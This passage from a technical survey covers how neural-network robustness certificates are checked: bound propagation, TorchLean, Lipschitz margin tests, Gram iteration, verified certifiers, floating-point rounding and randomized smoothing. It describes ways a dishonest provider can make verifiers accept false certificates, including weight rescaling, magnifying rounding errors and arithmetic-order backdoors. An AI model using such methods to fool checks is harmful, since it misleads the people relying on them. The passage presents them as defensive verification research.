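The CROWN family of methods, which includes the αβ-CROWN verifier from the previous section, bounds each neuron by linear functions of the network's input. A weighted sum of linear functions is still linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. If a ReLU's input $s$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line joining its two ends:

$$\text{ReLU}(s) \le \frac{u(s - l)}{u - l}.$$

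For the toy network, this is the line $(s+1)/2$ from the previous section, which gave $y \le 1$, the exact maximum, without a split.

Any line $\alpha s$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU with input $s$, but the choice of slope affects how tight the final bound is. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the toy network's two ReLUs, the lower bound is $y \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)x$. Equal slopes give $y \ge 0$, the true minimum, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only $y \ge x$, which allows $y$ to be as low as −1. In a large network, an optimizer adjusts thousands of slopes to get the best final bound.

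The provider sends the slopes, an interval for each ReLU's input, and the linear bounds for each neuron. The checker goes through the network once from input to output, recomputing each layer's bounds from the previous layer's and comparing them with the provider's. It accepts if the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other score. This takes more work than running the network, since each neuron's bound can have a coefficient for every input, but the checker doesn't have to search or optimize.

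The slopes are the only part that takes real effort to find, and the checker doesn't need to trust them. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a careless or dishonest provider who stays in that range can only make the bound looser. A slope of 2 would give a false bound, so the checker has to confirm the range. (The provider can also export each bound's multipliers for exact checking, much like a Farkas vector, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes.)

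### TorchLean

A provider usually trains a network in one program, exports it to a file, and gives the file to a verifier. If the two programs differ in a detail such as how they pad the edges of an image, the certificate may be valid only for a different function from the one in use. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once, as a graph of basic operations in the proof assistant Lean, and using that graph to run the network, compute its bounds and check certificates.

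George and colleagues proved in Lean that the interval bounds are sound for a whole graph. If the input lies in its stated range and each node's range follows from the earlier ones by the interval rule, then every node's value lies in its range. The proof takes the nodes in the order the network computes them, so the earlier ranges are always established first. For linear bounds, the proofs cover only selected operations. Other operations use looser bounds or are not supported in the strongest theorems. George and colleagues also proved that the translation from program to graph preserves meaning, but only for a restricted class of programs.

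Several parts remain outside the proofs:

- **The optimizer that finds the slopes.** This is harmless, because the checker recomputes the bounds.
- **The script that converts standard model files into TorchLean's format.** A mistake here would put the wrong network into the graph.
- **The GPU code that runs networks quickly.** TorchLean assumes, and does not prove, that this code matches the graph.
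- **The arithmetic of real hardware.** TorchLean has a bit-level model of 32-bit floating-point numbers, but nobody has proved that a particular chip and its software follow it.

So "the same graph" is a strong guarantee about what TorchLean analyses, but a weaker one about what a fast deployment computes. For the benchmark below, the checker also used ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's logic cannot be used to reason about, so those results require more trust than a normal Lean theorem.

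The first robustness test used a classifier for small images of digits, with 64 inputs and no hidden layers. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of the 360 against changes of up to 0.02 in every input. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. Because the network has no ReLUs, the test is better evidence of the checker's speed than of its ability to certify more complex networks.

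A harder test had 30 problems on digit-recognition networks, in the style of the annual verification competition. Intervals proved none and linear bounds proved 6. Giving Lean optimized slopes cut the time from 22.6 to 14.2 seconds, but the number proved stayed at 6. An outside optimizer proved 13, though results from the optimizer's GPU version count as trusted only after Lean has replayed the bounds. The paper suggests that further progress needs either splitting or better bounds inside the network. TorchLean's format allows certificates that divide the input region into pieces, but checking time grows with the number of pieces, as it does for the exact verifiers' trees.

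### The Lipschitz margin test

Bound propagation needs a new pass for every input it certifies. A Lipschitz certificate does most of the work once for the whole network.

Let $j$ be the predicted class at an input $\hat{x}$, and let $m_i(x) = f_j(x) - f_i(x)$ be its margin over another class $i$. Suppose $L_i$ is a Lipschitz constant for this margin, so that

$$|m_i(x) - m_i(\hat{x})| \le L_i \|x - \hat{x}\|$$

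for every $x$. Within distance $r$ of $\hat{x}$, the margin can fall by at most $L_i r$. If $m_i(\hat{x}) > L_i r$ for every other class, all the margins stay positive and the prediction cannot change. Papers usually write the radius as ε, so the test reads "margin greater than $L$ times ε".

For example, with a margin of 3 and $L = 5$, the test passes for every $r$ below $3/5$, so the certified radius is 0.6. At exactly that distance, the two scores could tie.

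Computing the smallest valid $L$ is NP-hard, so in practice people use an upper limit that they can get from the layers separately. The spectral norm of a matrix $W$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measured by straight-line length. If two inputs to a layer are a distance $d$ apart, the weighted sums are at most $\|W\| d$ apart, since the added constants cancel. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. For a network with $k$ layers, then,

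$$L \le \|W_1\| \times \|W_2\| \times \cdots \times \|W_k\|.$$

For the margin between two classes, the last factor can be the length of the difference between those classes' rows of weights.

This product can be well above the true Lipschitz constant. In the toy network, both layers have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2. But $y = |x|$ never changes faster than $x$ does, so the true constant is 1. The product is too large because it doesn't account for at most one of the two ReLUs being active at a time. At $\hat{x} = 0.4$, the distance from $y$ to the near/far threshold is 0.6. Dividing this by the product certifies a radius of 0.3, half the true radius of 0.6.

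Once the buyer has a constant for each pair of classes, checking a prediction takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one comparison per competing class. The constants depend only on the weights, so the buyer can compute them without the provider's help.

### Training a network to pass

An ordinary network will almost certainly fail this test because its Lipschitz constants are enormous. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) made the test useful by building it into training. The method adds an extra output that means "not robust here". Its score is the highest that any competing class could reach, relative to the predicted class, if the input moved by the full radius. When this output has the highest score, the network returns no class. The extra output is never the right answer in the training data, so training penalizes the network whenever an image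 fails the test, which pushes the constants down.

The table gives results for these networks and the accuracy from ordinary training. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the other two datasets contain small colour photographs. The last column counts images that the network still classified correctly after an attack searched for a counterexample.

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy | Correct and certified | Correct under attack |
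|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 32.3% |

The ordinary networks had no certified images. On CIFAR-10, training networks to pass the check lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. For a further 11% of the images (the difference between the last two columns), the check fails but the attack finds no counterexample. Some of these images may have a counterexample that the attack missed, and the rest are robust images that the check rejects.

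Loose constants explain part of this gap. Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs between which the scores changed fastest. The fastest change they found was 83% of the calculated limit on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Using 70% of the limit as the constant on CIFAR-10 would raise the certified share from 58% to 64%, but it isn't safe to use because the search may have missed a faster change.

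A Lipschitz constant for the neighbourhood of each image can be tighter than one for the whole input space, because a network may be steep only in places where no real images occur. But Leino and colleagues prove that a global constant is no obstacle in principle. If a classifier can certify a finite set of inputs using local constants, another classifier gives the same answers on those inputs and certifies all of them with one global constant. This second classifier's score rises at a steady rate with distance from the boundary between classes. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, or that the product of norms will be close to its true constant.

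In return, checking is fast. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for an earlier method based on linear programming.

A buyer comparing certificates should check how each one measures distance. The radii in the table are straight-line distances, while interval bounds most naturally suit limits on the change to each pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing all of them by $\delta$ moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{784}\,\delta = 28\delta$. A radius of 0.3 therefore covers a simultaneous change of only about 0.011 to every pixel. Leino and colleagues found that their product of Lipschitz constants gives a loose bound when adapted to per-pixel limits.

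### Bounding the norms from above

Power iteration, the standard way to compute a spectral norm, is unsafe for certificates because it can underestimate the norm. It starts with a random vector $v$, repeatedly multiplies it by $W^\top W$, and returns the stretch $\|Wv\| / \|v\|$. The vector usually turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, but until it gets there, the estimate is too low. The certified radius is the margin divided by $L$, so a low estimate makes the radius too large. In the example above, an estimate of 4 instead of the true 5 would give a radius of 0.75 instead of 0.6, and there could be a counterexample at 0.7.

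Gram iteration approaches the norm from the other side. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, replace the matrix $W$ by $W^\top W$, do the same to the result, and so on. Each step squares the matrix's singular values, which are its stretch factors along certain perpendicular directions, so the largest one soon dominates. They then take the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be less than the largest one. Taking roots to undo the squaring gives, after $n$ steps,

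$$\|W\| \le \left( \|W^{(n)}\|_F \right)^{1/2^n}.$$

A matrix that doubles a vector's first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has spectral norm 2. Suppose power iteration on this matrix starts from the vector $(1, 1)$.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Gram iteration can safely be stopped early, because the worst result is a radius smaller than necessary. Power iteration can also miss the true constant however long it runs. Started from the vector $(0, 1)$, it returns 1, which is half the true constant and so doubles the claimed radius.

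In Delattre and colleagues' tests, Gram iteration converged to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices. An implementation also has to rescale the matrix to prevent overflow, and the result is an upper bound only if the implementation undoes the rescaling at the end. For convolutional layers, their theorem assumes that the layer wraps around at the edges of the image, whereas most networks pad the edges with a constant. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) addresses both kinds of padding.

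Leino and colleagues use power iteration. They accept rough estimates during training, since those affect only how well the network learns, and run the iteration to convergence before certifying anything. The converged estimate is still not a guarantee, and the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that the same concern applies to several approaches.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

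The published code for these networks had more direct problems. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make it accept false claims:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a tiny number to a vector's length during power iteration. With small weights, this made the estimated norm far too low.
- When all the scores were equal, the code certified the output at every radius, even though such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes.
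- With extremely small weights, rounding made the constants come out as zero, and the code then certified everything.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first flaw by training an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The code then counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correct and certified at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images. A dishonest provider could have published this network as robust.

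Their replacement is written in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier proves that code meets its specification. They proved that the Gram iteration code never returns less than the spectral norm, that the constants computed from those norms are valid for every pair of classes, and that the final test accepts an output only if the prediction is robust at the stated radius. The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places after each step and adds an allowance for the error.

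The proof by Tobler and colleagues takes as axioms the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fact that the spectral norm of $W^\top W$ is the square of the spectral norm of $W$, and the fact that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm. These are textbook results, so the main risk is that they were written down incorrectly. The buyer also has to trust Dafny's verifier and compiler.

They tested the certifier on three networks trained with Leino and colleagues' method. Fashion MNIST contains small images of clothing.

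| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
| Radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Correct and certified | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute constants | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

The verified code certifies a share of images at most 0.3 percentage points below that of the unverified code on the same networks. For MNIST, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the predictions could be robust, so the check unnecessarily rejected at most 1.72% of the test images.

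Computing the constants takes time because it requires exact arithmetic on large matrices, here on a 2021 laptop, but the buyer does this only once per network. After that, each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds to certify, whatever the size of the network. Checking the nine minimized proofs for a single image would take about 55 minutes at the average checking time for CORA in the previous section. The networks differ, so this is only a comparison of scale.

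The certifier's main limitation is that it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, although Tobler and colleagues say that supporting biases would be straightforward. Such networks do badly on CIFAR-10, where theirs is correct and certified on 35.95% of images. They cite 78.1% at the same radius for the best networks with unverified certifiers.

The proof also assumes the network computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to a verified certifier of this kind and a method that accounts for the rounding.

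## Rounding: when the network computes differently from the proof

The robustness proofs in the last two sections mostly treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the running network computes a slightly different function, and the proof does not necessarily hold for it.

Networks often run in float32, a format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) fits, but the next one doesn't, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again. This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition:

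$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

In float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1, and the same problem starts only at $2^{53}$. A neuron may add thousands of numbers, and its computed output depends on both the order of addition and the precision.

Rounding can produce a false certificate in two ways. The checker may miscalculate its bound, or the bound may be correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong for the network as it actually runs, with rounding.

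### Rounding in the checker

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacked the checker's arithmetic in a simple case, a two-class linear classifier that computes $w \cdot x + b$ and chooses the class by its sign. The exact certified radius is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$, so in real arithmetic there is no counterexample inside it. The attack moves an input to the edge of the computed radius, straight towards the class boundary, and then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. Against classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart, it succeeded on up to 23% of a classifier's test images. Most of these successes also depended on rounding error in the measured distance. When the true distance had to be within the radius, the highest success rate was 0.16%.

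No fixed safety amount subtracted from every radius is enough in all cases, because the rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a case where the error reached about 1,000.

Two repairs do work. One is to calculate with exact fractions, as Tobler and colleagues do. The other is outward rounding, which replaces each number by an interval and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the true value stays inside. The checker then reports the lower end of the final interval as the radius. With outward rounding, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell from about 50% to zero. (Randomized smoothing, which the next section covers, has the same weakness.)

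Both repairs make the checker right about the real-number network. They have no effect on what the deployed network computes.

### Rounding in the network

Suppose someone gives the toy network $y = |x|$ an extra hidden unit that adds 1,000,000 to $y$ and an output layer that subtracts it. In real arithmetic, the network still outputs "near" whenever $|x| < 1$, so a certificate with radius 0.58 at $\hat{x} = 0.4$ is valid.

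In float32, however, the numbers just above a million are 1/16 apart. At $x = 0.97$ the hidden unit's output rounds to 1,000,001, the final output is 1, and the network returns "far". This $x$ is only 0.57 from $\hat{x}$, so it is a counterexample for the running network, but a checker that uses exact fractions would still accept the certificate.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to search for such failures systematically. They tested the exact verifier MIPVerify against five ways of running the same image classifiers in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. For each test image, they reduced the brightness until the verifier only just accepted it as robust. They then used the verifier to find the image in the surrounding region that came closest to a different class, and made tiny random changes to that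 image until the running network misclassified it.

This worked in 82 of 320 combinations of image and implementation. Of those 82, 32 involved the implementation that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the solver's errors from the network's. But as Jia and Rinard point out, an exact solver would help only if the network's arithmetic were exact too.

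An exact verifier is especially vulnerable to rounding errors because it certifies right up to the boundary, while looser methods leave some margin. CROWN, the bound-propagation method from the previous section, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard also got CROWN to certify wrongly when they could choose the network's weights, as a dishonest provider can. Verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 isn't safe either, because whoever chooses the weights can build a network that magnifies its rounding errors.

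### Sound in theory and sound in practice

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if it never accepts a false claim about the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if it never accepts a false claim about the network as it runs on a particular system.

To show the difference, they built digit classifiers with a backdoor triggered by how the computer carries out the arithmetic, not by the image. One neuron computes a sum such as $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, and the result determines whether the network answers normally or wrongly. One of these classifiers, running in PyTorch on a GPU, classified 98.11% of test images correctly when given them in batches of ten, but 0.11% when given them one at a time.

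They then gave four backdoored networks to eight well-known verifiers, some in several configurations. Every verifier missed at least two of the backdoors, even though some of them round outwards. The reason is that outward rounding covers only the order of addition that the verifier itself uses. Take the sum

$$1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}.$$

Adding from left to right is exact in float32 at every step and gives 4, so outward rounding returns the interval from 4 to 4. A machine that starts with $2^{24}$ loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0, which is outside that interval. The hardest backdoor uses this sum with 512 ones. Szász and colleagues tried eight systems, and none added the numbers in an order that triggered this backdoor. They argue that a verifier should still catch it, because it is very hard to list the orders that a complex system might use.

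A verifier can't try every order because there are far too many. Finding the order that gives the lowest result would be enough for a lower bound, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, like a closely related problem.

The provider usually doesn't choose the order either. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), it depends on how many numbers a processor handles at once and on which version of a routine the software selects at startup. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how two GPU models can group the same numbers differently.

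Even on one machine, the order of additions may vary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that on an Nvidia GPU, the software and the shape of the input normally fix the order, so a run is repeatable if both stay the same. But some routines let parallel threads add to a shared total as they finish, so the order can change from run to run. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports an operation that gave three different outputs in 10,000 identical runs on AMD hardware.

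One response is to fix the order of additions and verify exactly that computation. Another is to make the order irrelevant, as *Spec2Weights* does for networks whose weights and inputs are whole numbers or short binary fractions. In each layer, every term of a sum is then a multiple of some small unit. If the terms' absolute values total at most $2^{24}$ units, float32 represents every partial sum exactly, so all orders give the same answer. Jia and Rinard similarly suggest quantized networks, which restrict weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid. Most trained networks don't meet these conditions without modification.

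A third response is to bound the error for all orders at once, which gives a looser bound but doesn't require knowing the order. For $n$ numbers in float32, the rounding error of the sum is at most about $(n-1) \times 2^{-24}$ times the total of their absolute values. In the example above, $n = 6$ and the absolute values total just over $2^{25}$, so the error is at most about 10. The computed result must therefore lie between about −6 and 14, which includes both 4 and 0.

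### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* applies this kind of bound to the Lipschitz margin test. Murray had helped build the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which assumes the network doesn't round. The Lipschitz test underestimates the true radius, and the gap might have been large enough to cover the network's rounding error.

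In the toy network, the slack protects against small rounding errors but not large ones. The product of spectral norms certifies a radius of only 0.3 at $\hat{x} = 0.4$, so $x$ stays below 0.7, and adding and then subtracting a million can't round the output up to 1. Adding and subtracting ten million can, because float32 numbers of that size are 1 apart. At $x = 0.65$ the output becomes 1 and the network classifies $x$ as "far".

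Murray ran three searches on the digit, clothing and photograph classifiers (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) from the original evaluation of the certifier.

The first search looked for counterexamples at any radius and found them for all three models, at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. These radii are far too small to matter in practice, but the counterexamples prove that the slack doesn't make the certificates sound.

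The second search used ordinary test images at the standard radii (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), allowed only changes that give a valid 8-bit image, and found no counterexamples. Rounding errors can overturn a certificate only if they exceed both the amount by which the image passed the test and the test's built-in slack, and in ordinary float32 models these errors are tiny. The result is good evidence but not a proof, because the search can miss counterexamples.

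In the third search, the attacker could also choose the weights. Murray added a constant of one to four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the toy example. The output layer then added very large numbers, which increased the rounding errors about a millionfold. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same because they don't depend on added constants.

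| Altered model | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These numbers are lower bounds, again because the search can miss counterexamples. Checking the models' accuracy would not reveal the attack. The altered MNIST model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000. For a buyer who distrusts the provider, this result matters more than the reassuring one for ordinary models.

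### Subtracting a bound on the rounding error

Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so the running network has no useful Lipschitz constant, and choosing a larger constant can't fix the problem. Murray keeps the constant $L$ of the real-number network and bounds the rounding error separately.

Let $\hat{m}$ be the margin over a competing class that the running network computes at $\hat{x}$. Let $E_0$ bound the rounding error in the margin at $\hat{x}$, and let $E_r$ bound it at every input within distance $r$. The certifier accepts if, for every competing class,

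$$\hat{m} - L r - E_0 - E_r > 0.$$

If the computed margin at $\hat{x}$ is $\hat{m}$, the real margin there is at least $\hat{m} - E_0$. At any other input within distance $r$, the real margin is lower by at most $L r$, and the margin the network computes is below the real one by at most $E_r$. The computed margin at that input is therefore at least $\hat{m} - E_0 - L r - E_r$. If this bound is positive, the prediction can't have changed.

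The error bounds come from a single pass through the network. If $D_i$ limits how far the running network's values after layer $i$ can be from the real ones, then

$$D_i = \alpha_i D_{i-1} + \beta_i, \qquad D_0 = 0.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the errors it receives. The term $\beta_i$ bounds the rounding errors the layer itself adds. It grows with the number of terms in each sum and the size of the values, and is valid for any order of addition. The certifier also confirms at each layer that no value can exceed the largest float32 number, since the error formulas don't apply after an overflow.

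These bounds use the worst-case error at every layer, so they are often much larger than the actual error. Before deployment, the provider can tighten them by also running the network in float64, where rounding errors are negligible. The difference between the two runs gives a better $E_0$, and the sizes of the float64 values give a better $E_r$. The certifier adds the worst-case float64 error, so the guarantee still holds.

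The new certifier rejected every counterexample from the three searches. On the altered models, it certified nothing at the standard radii. The next table shows how much it lowers the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified on ordinary float32 models. EMNIST contains handwritten characters in two versions, and HIGGS is a particle-physics task with 28 input values. Times are per input on a laptop, without and with the measurements.

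| Model | Ignoring network rounding | With rounding bound | With measurements | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2.0 / 5.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 3.8 / 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 5.7 / 14.3 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 3.5 / 8.0 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 7.7 / 16.4 |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4.1 / 13.9 |

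On CIFAR-10 the rounding bound removes more than half of the certified and correct images, and the measurements recover a little over half of that loss. The loss is large because the inputs are long relative to the certified radius, not because of the network's size, since the 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. The error bounds start from the image's length as a vector plus the certified radius. This total is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values, and 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST model. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while $L r$ depends only on the radius. On CIFAR-10 the allowance is, on average, slightly larger than $L r$.

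Murray also speeds up the one-off computation of the spectral norms by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proven bound on its rounding error. For CIFAR-10, the computation takes 19.5 seconds instead of many hours.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, an older verifier based on bound propagation, also accounts for the network's rounding. Murray used its GPU version, GPUPoly, for comparison. As supplied, GPUPoly's float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image models, because its own float32 calculations lose too much precision. Murray modified it to calculate in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the network. The modified version undercounts that rounding and checks a smaller region around each image, both of which favour GPUPoly. However, all five models were trained using methods designed for the Lipschitz test, which favours that test.

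| Correct and certified, before → after allowing for float32 rounding | Murray, with measurements | GPUPoly, modified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% → 95.31% | 97.09% → 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% → 79.08% | 49.43% → 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% → 27.52% | 41.26% → 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% → 75.01% | 74.46% → 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% → 70.06% | 54.54% → 0.69% |

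GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error at every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances accumulate with the depth and width of the network. Murray's method subtracts a single total allowance from the margin at the end. GPUPoly performs better on CIFAR-10 in real arithmetic because its bounds are tighter, but it loses that advantage when rounding is included. It was also slower, taking 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

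Neither tool loses any certificates when the networks run in float64, but neither can certify any images in 16-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit format float16 keeps only 11 binary digits, so the error allowance for a sum of 3,072 terms is larger than the sum of their absolute values. This is a serious limitation because accelerators often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Many multiply in 16 bits and add in float32, and Murray expects that modelling this properly would make certificates possible again.

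Low precision can also affect the Lipschitz constant itself. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that LipNeXt, a recent method for training very large certifiable networks, uses reduced precision to enforce its Lipschitz limit with less computation. Whether its constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, including training.

### What remains unverified

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, taking some textbook facts about spectral norms as axioms. The certifier that produced the results is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. Murray audited it and confirmed that its real-arithmetic part gives the same outputs as the earlier, verified certifier on the original three models. This evidence is useful but weaker than a proof that covers the code itself, which the earlier certifier had.

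Generative AI helped write both the proofs and the Python. This matters less for the proofs, because Rocq checks them no matter who wrote them, although a person still has to read the theorems and axioms. The Python has no equivalent check.

The guarantee also depends on the deployed software following standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, another widely used library, departs from them slightly by replacing extremely small float32 results with zero, so Murray ran the models with other code. The paper includes larger error terms that cover TensorFlow's behaviour, but their proof was done by hand, not in Rocq. The theory doesn't cover specialized hardware routines that depart from the standard rules in other ways.

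A buyer therefore needs to know how the network will run, and the model file may not contain that information. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, omits implementation details that this kind of verification needs. The certificate has to include them. Spec2Weights does this by requiring standard float32 rounding and listing settings that break its guarantee, including automatic 16-bit arithmetic and Winograd convolution.

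## Randomized smoothing: a certificate backed by random samples

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by running a network on many noisy copies of an input and counting how often it gives each answer. The certificates in the previous sections come from analysing the weights, which is slow or gives loose bounds for large networks. Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any size or design. However, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and covers a modified version of the network.

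### The smoothed classifier

Let $f$ be any classifier, here called the base network. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to predict after someone adds random noise to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr[f(x + \eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian, with an independent draw of standard deviation $\sigma$ for each input value.

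Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this method in 2019, using tools from differential privacy. Noise that hides whether one record is in a dataset can also hide a small change to an image. According to *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), Li and colleagues then improved the certified radius, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter later found the best possible one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). *Position* (2025) rates Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's kind of analysis as the best performing of the three.

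The smoothed classifier's output can differ from its base network's. The toy network from earlier sections outputs "near" when $|x| < 1$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a noisy copy of $x = 0.4$ stays between −1 and 1 with probability 0.882, so $g$ also outputs "near". With $\sigma = 2$, the noise pushes even $x = 0$ out of that range 62% of the time, and $g$ outputs "far" for every input. A certificate for $g$ therefore does not guarantee anything about $f$, and a buyer who wants the guarantee has to run the vote for every prediction.

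### The theorem

Suppose there are two classes and $f$ gives class A for noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p > 1/2$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns A at every input closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$ the certified radius is 0.64. With more than two classes, the theorem still applies if we treat all classes except the predicted one as a single class.

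The proof must cover the worst network consistent with $p$. If an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by $\delta$, and class A still wins if it gets more than half of the moved cloud. All we know about $f$ is that the region where it answers A contains at least a share $p$ of the original cloud. The worst case is the region of that size whose share of the cloud falls the most when the cloud moves.

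It should consist of the points whose probability falls most, relative to what it was. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the new density to the old one depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it rises steadily in that direction. The points that lose most are the ones the cloud moves away from. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, on the side opposite to the direction of the move. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.) That region's share of the moved cloud is

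$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < \sigma \Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the network with the flat boundary has the same $p$ and changes its answer just beyond $R$. For a particular network, though, the certified radius can be nearly exact or far too small. In the toy example with $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius at $x = 0.4$ is 0.593, and the true radius is almost exactly 0.6. With $\sigma = 2$, the certified radius at $x = 0$ is only about 0.6, although $g$ never changes its answer.

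### Counting votes

For a large network nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run the network on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the class with the most votes.
2. Run it on $n$ fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit $\underline{p}$, a number that exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$.
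4. If $\underline{p} > 1/2$, return the class and the radius $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a class picked for doing well in the first batch may have been lucky there.

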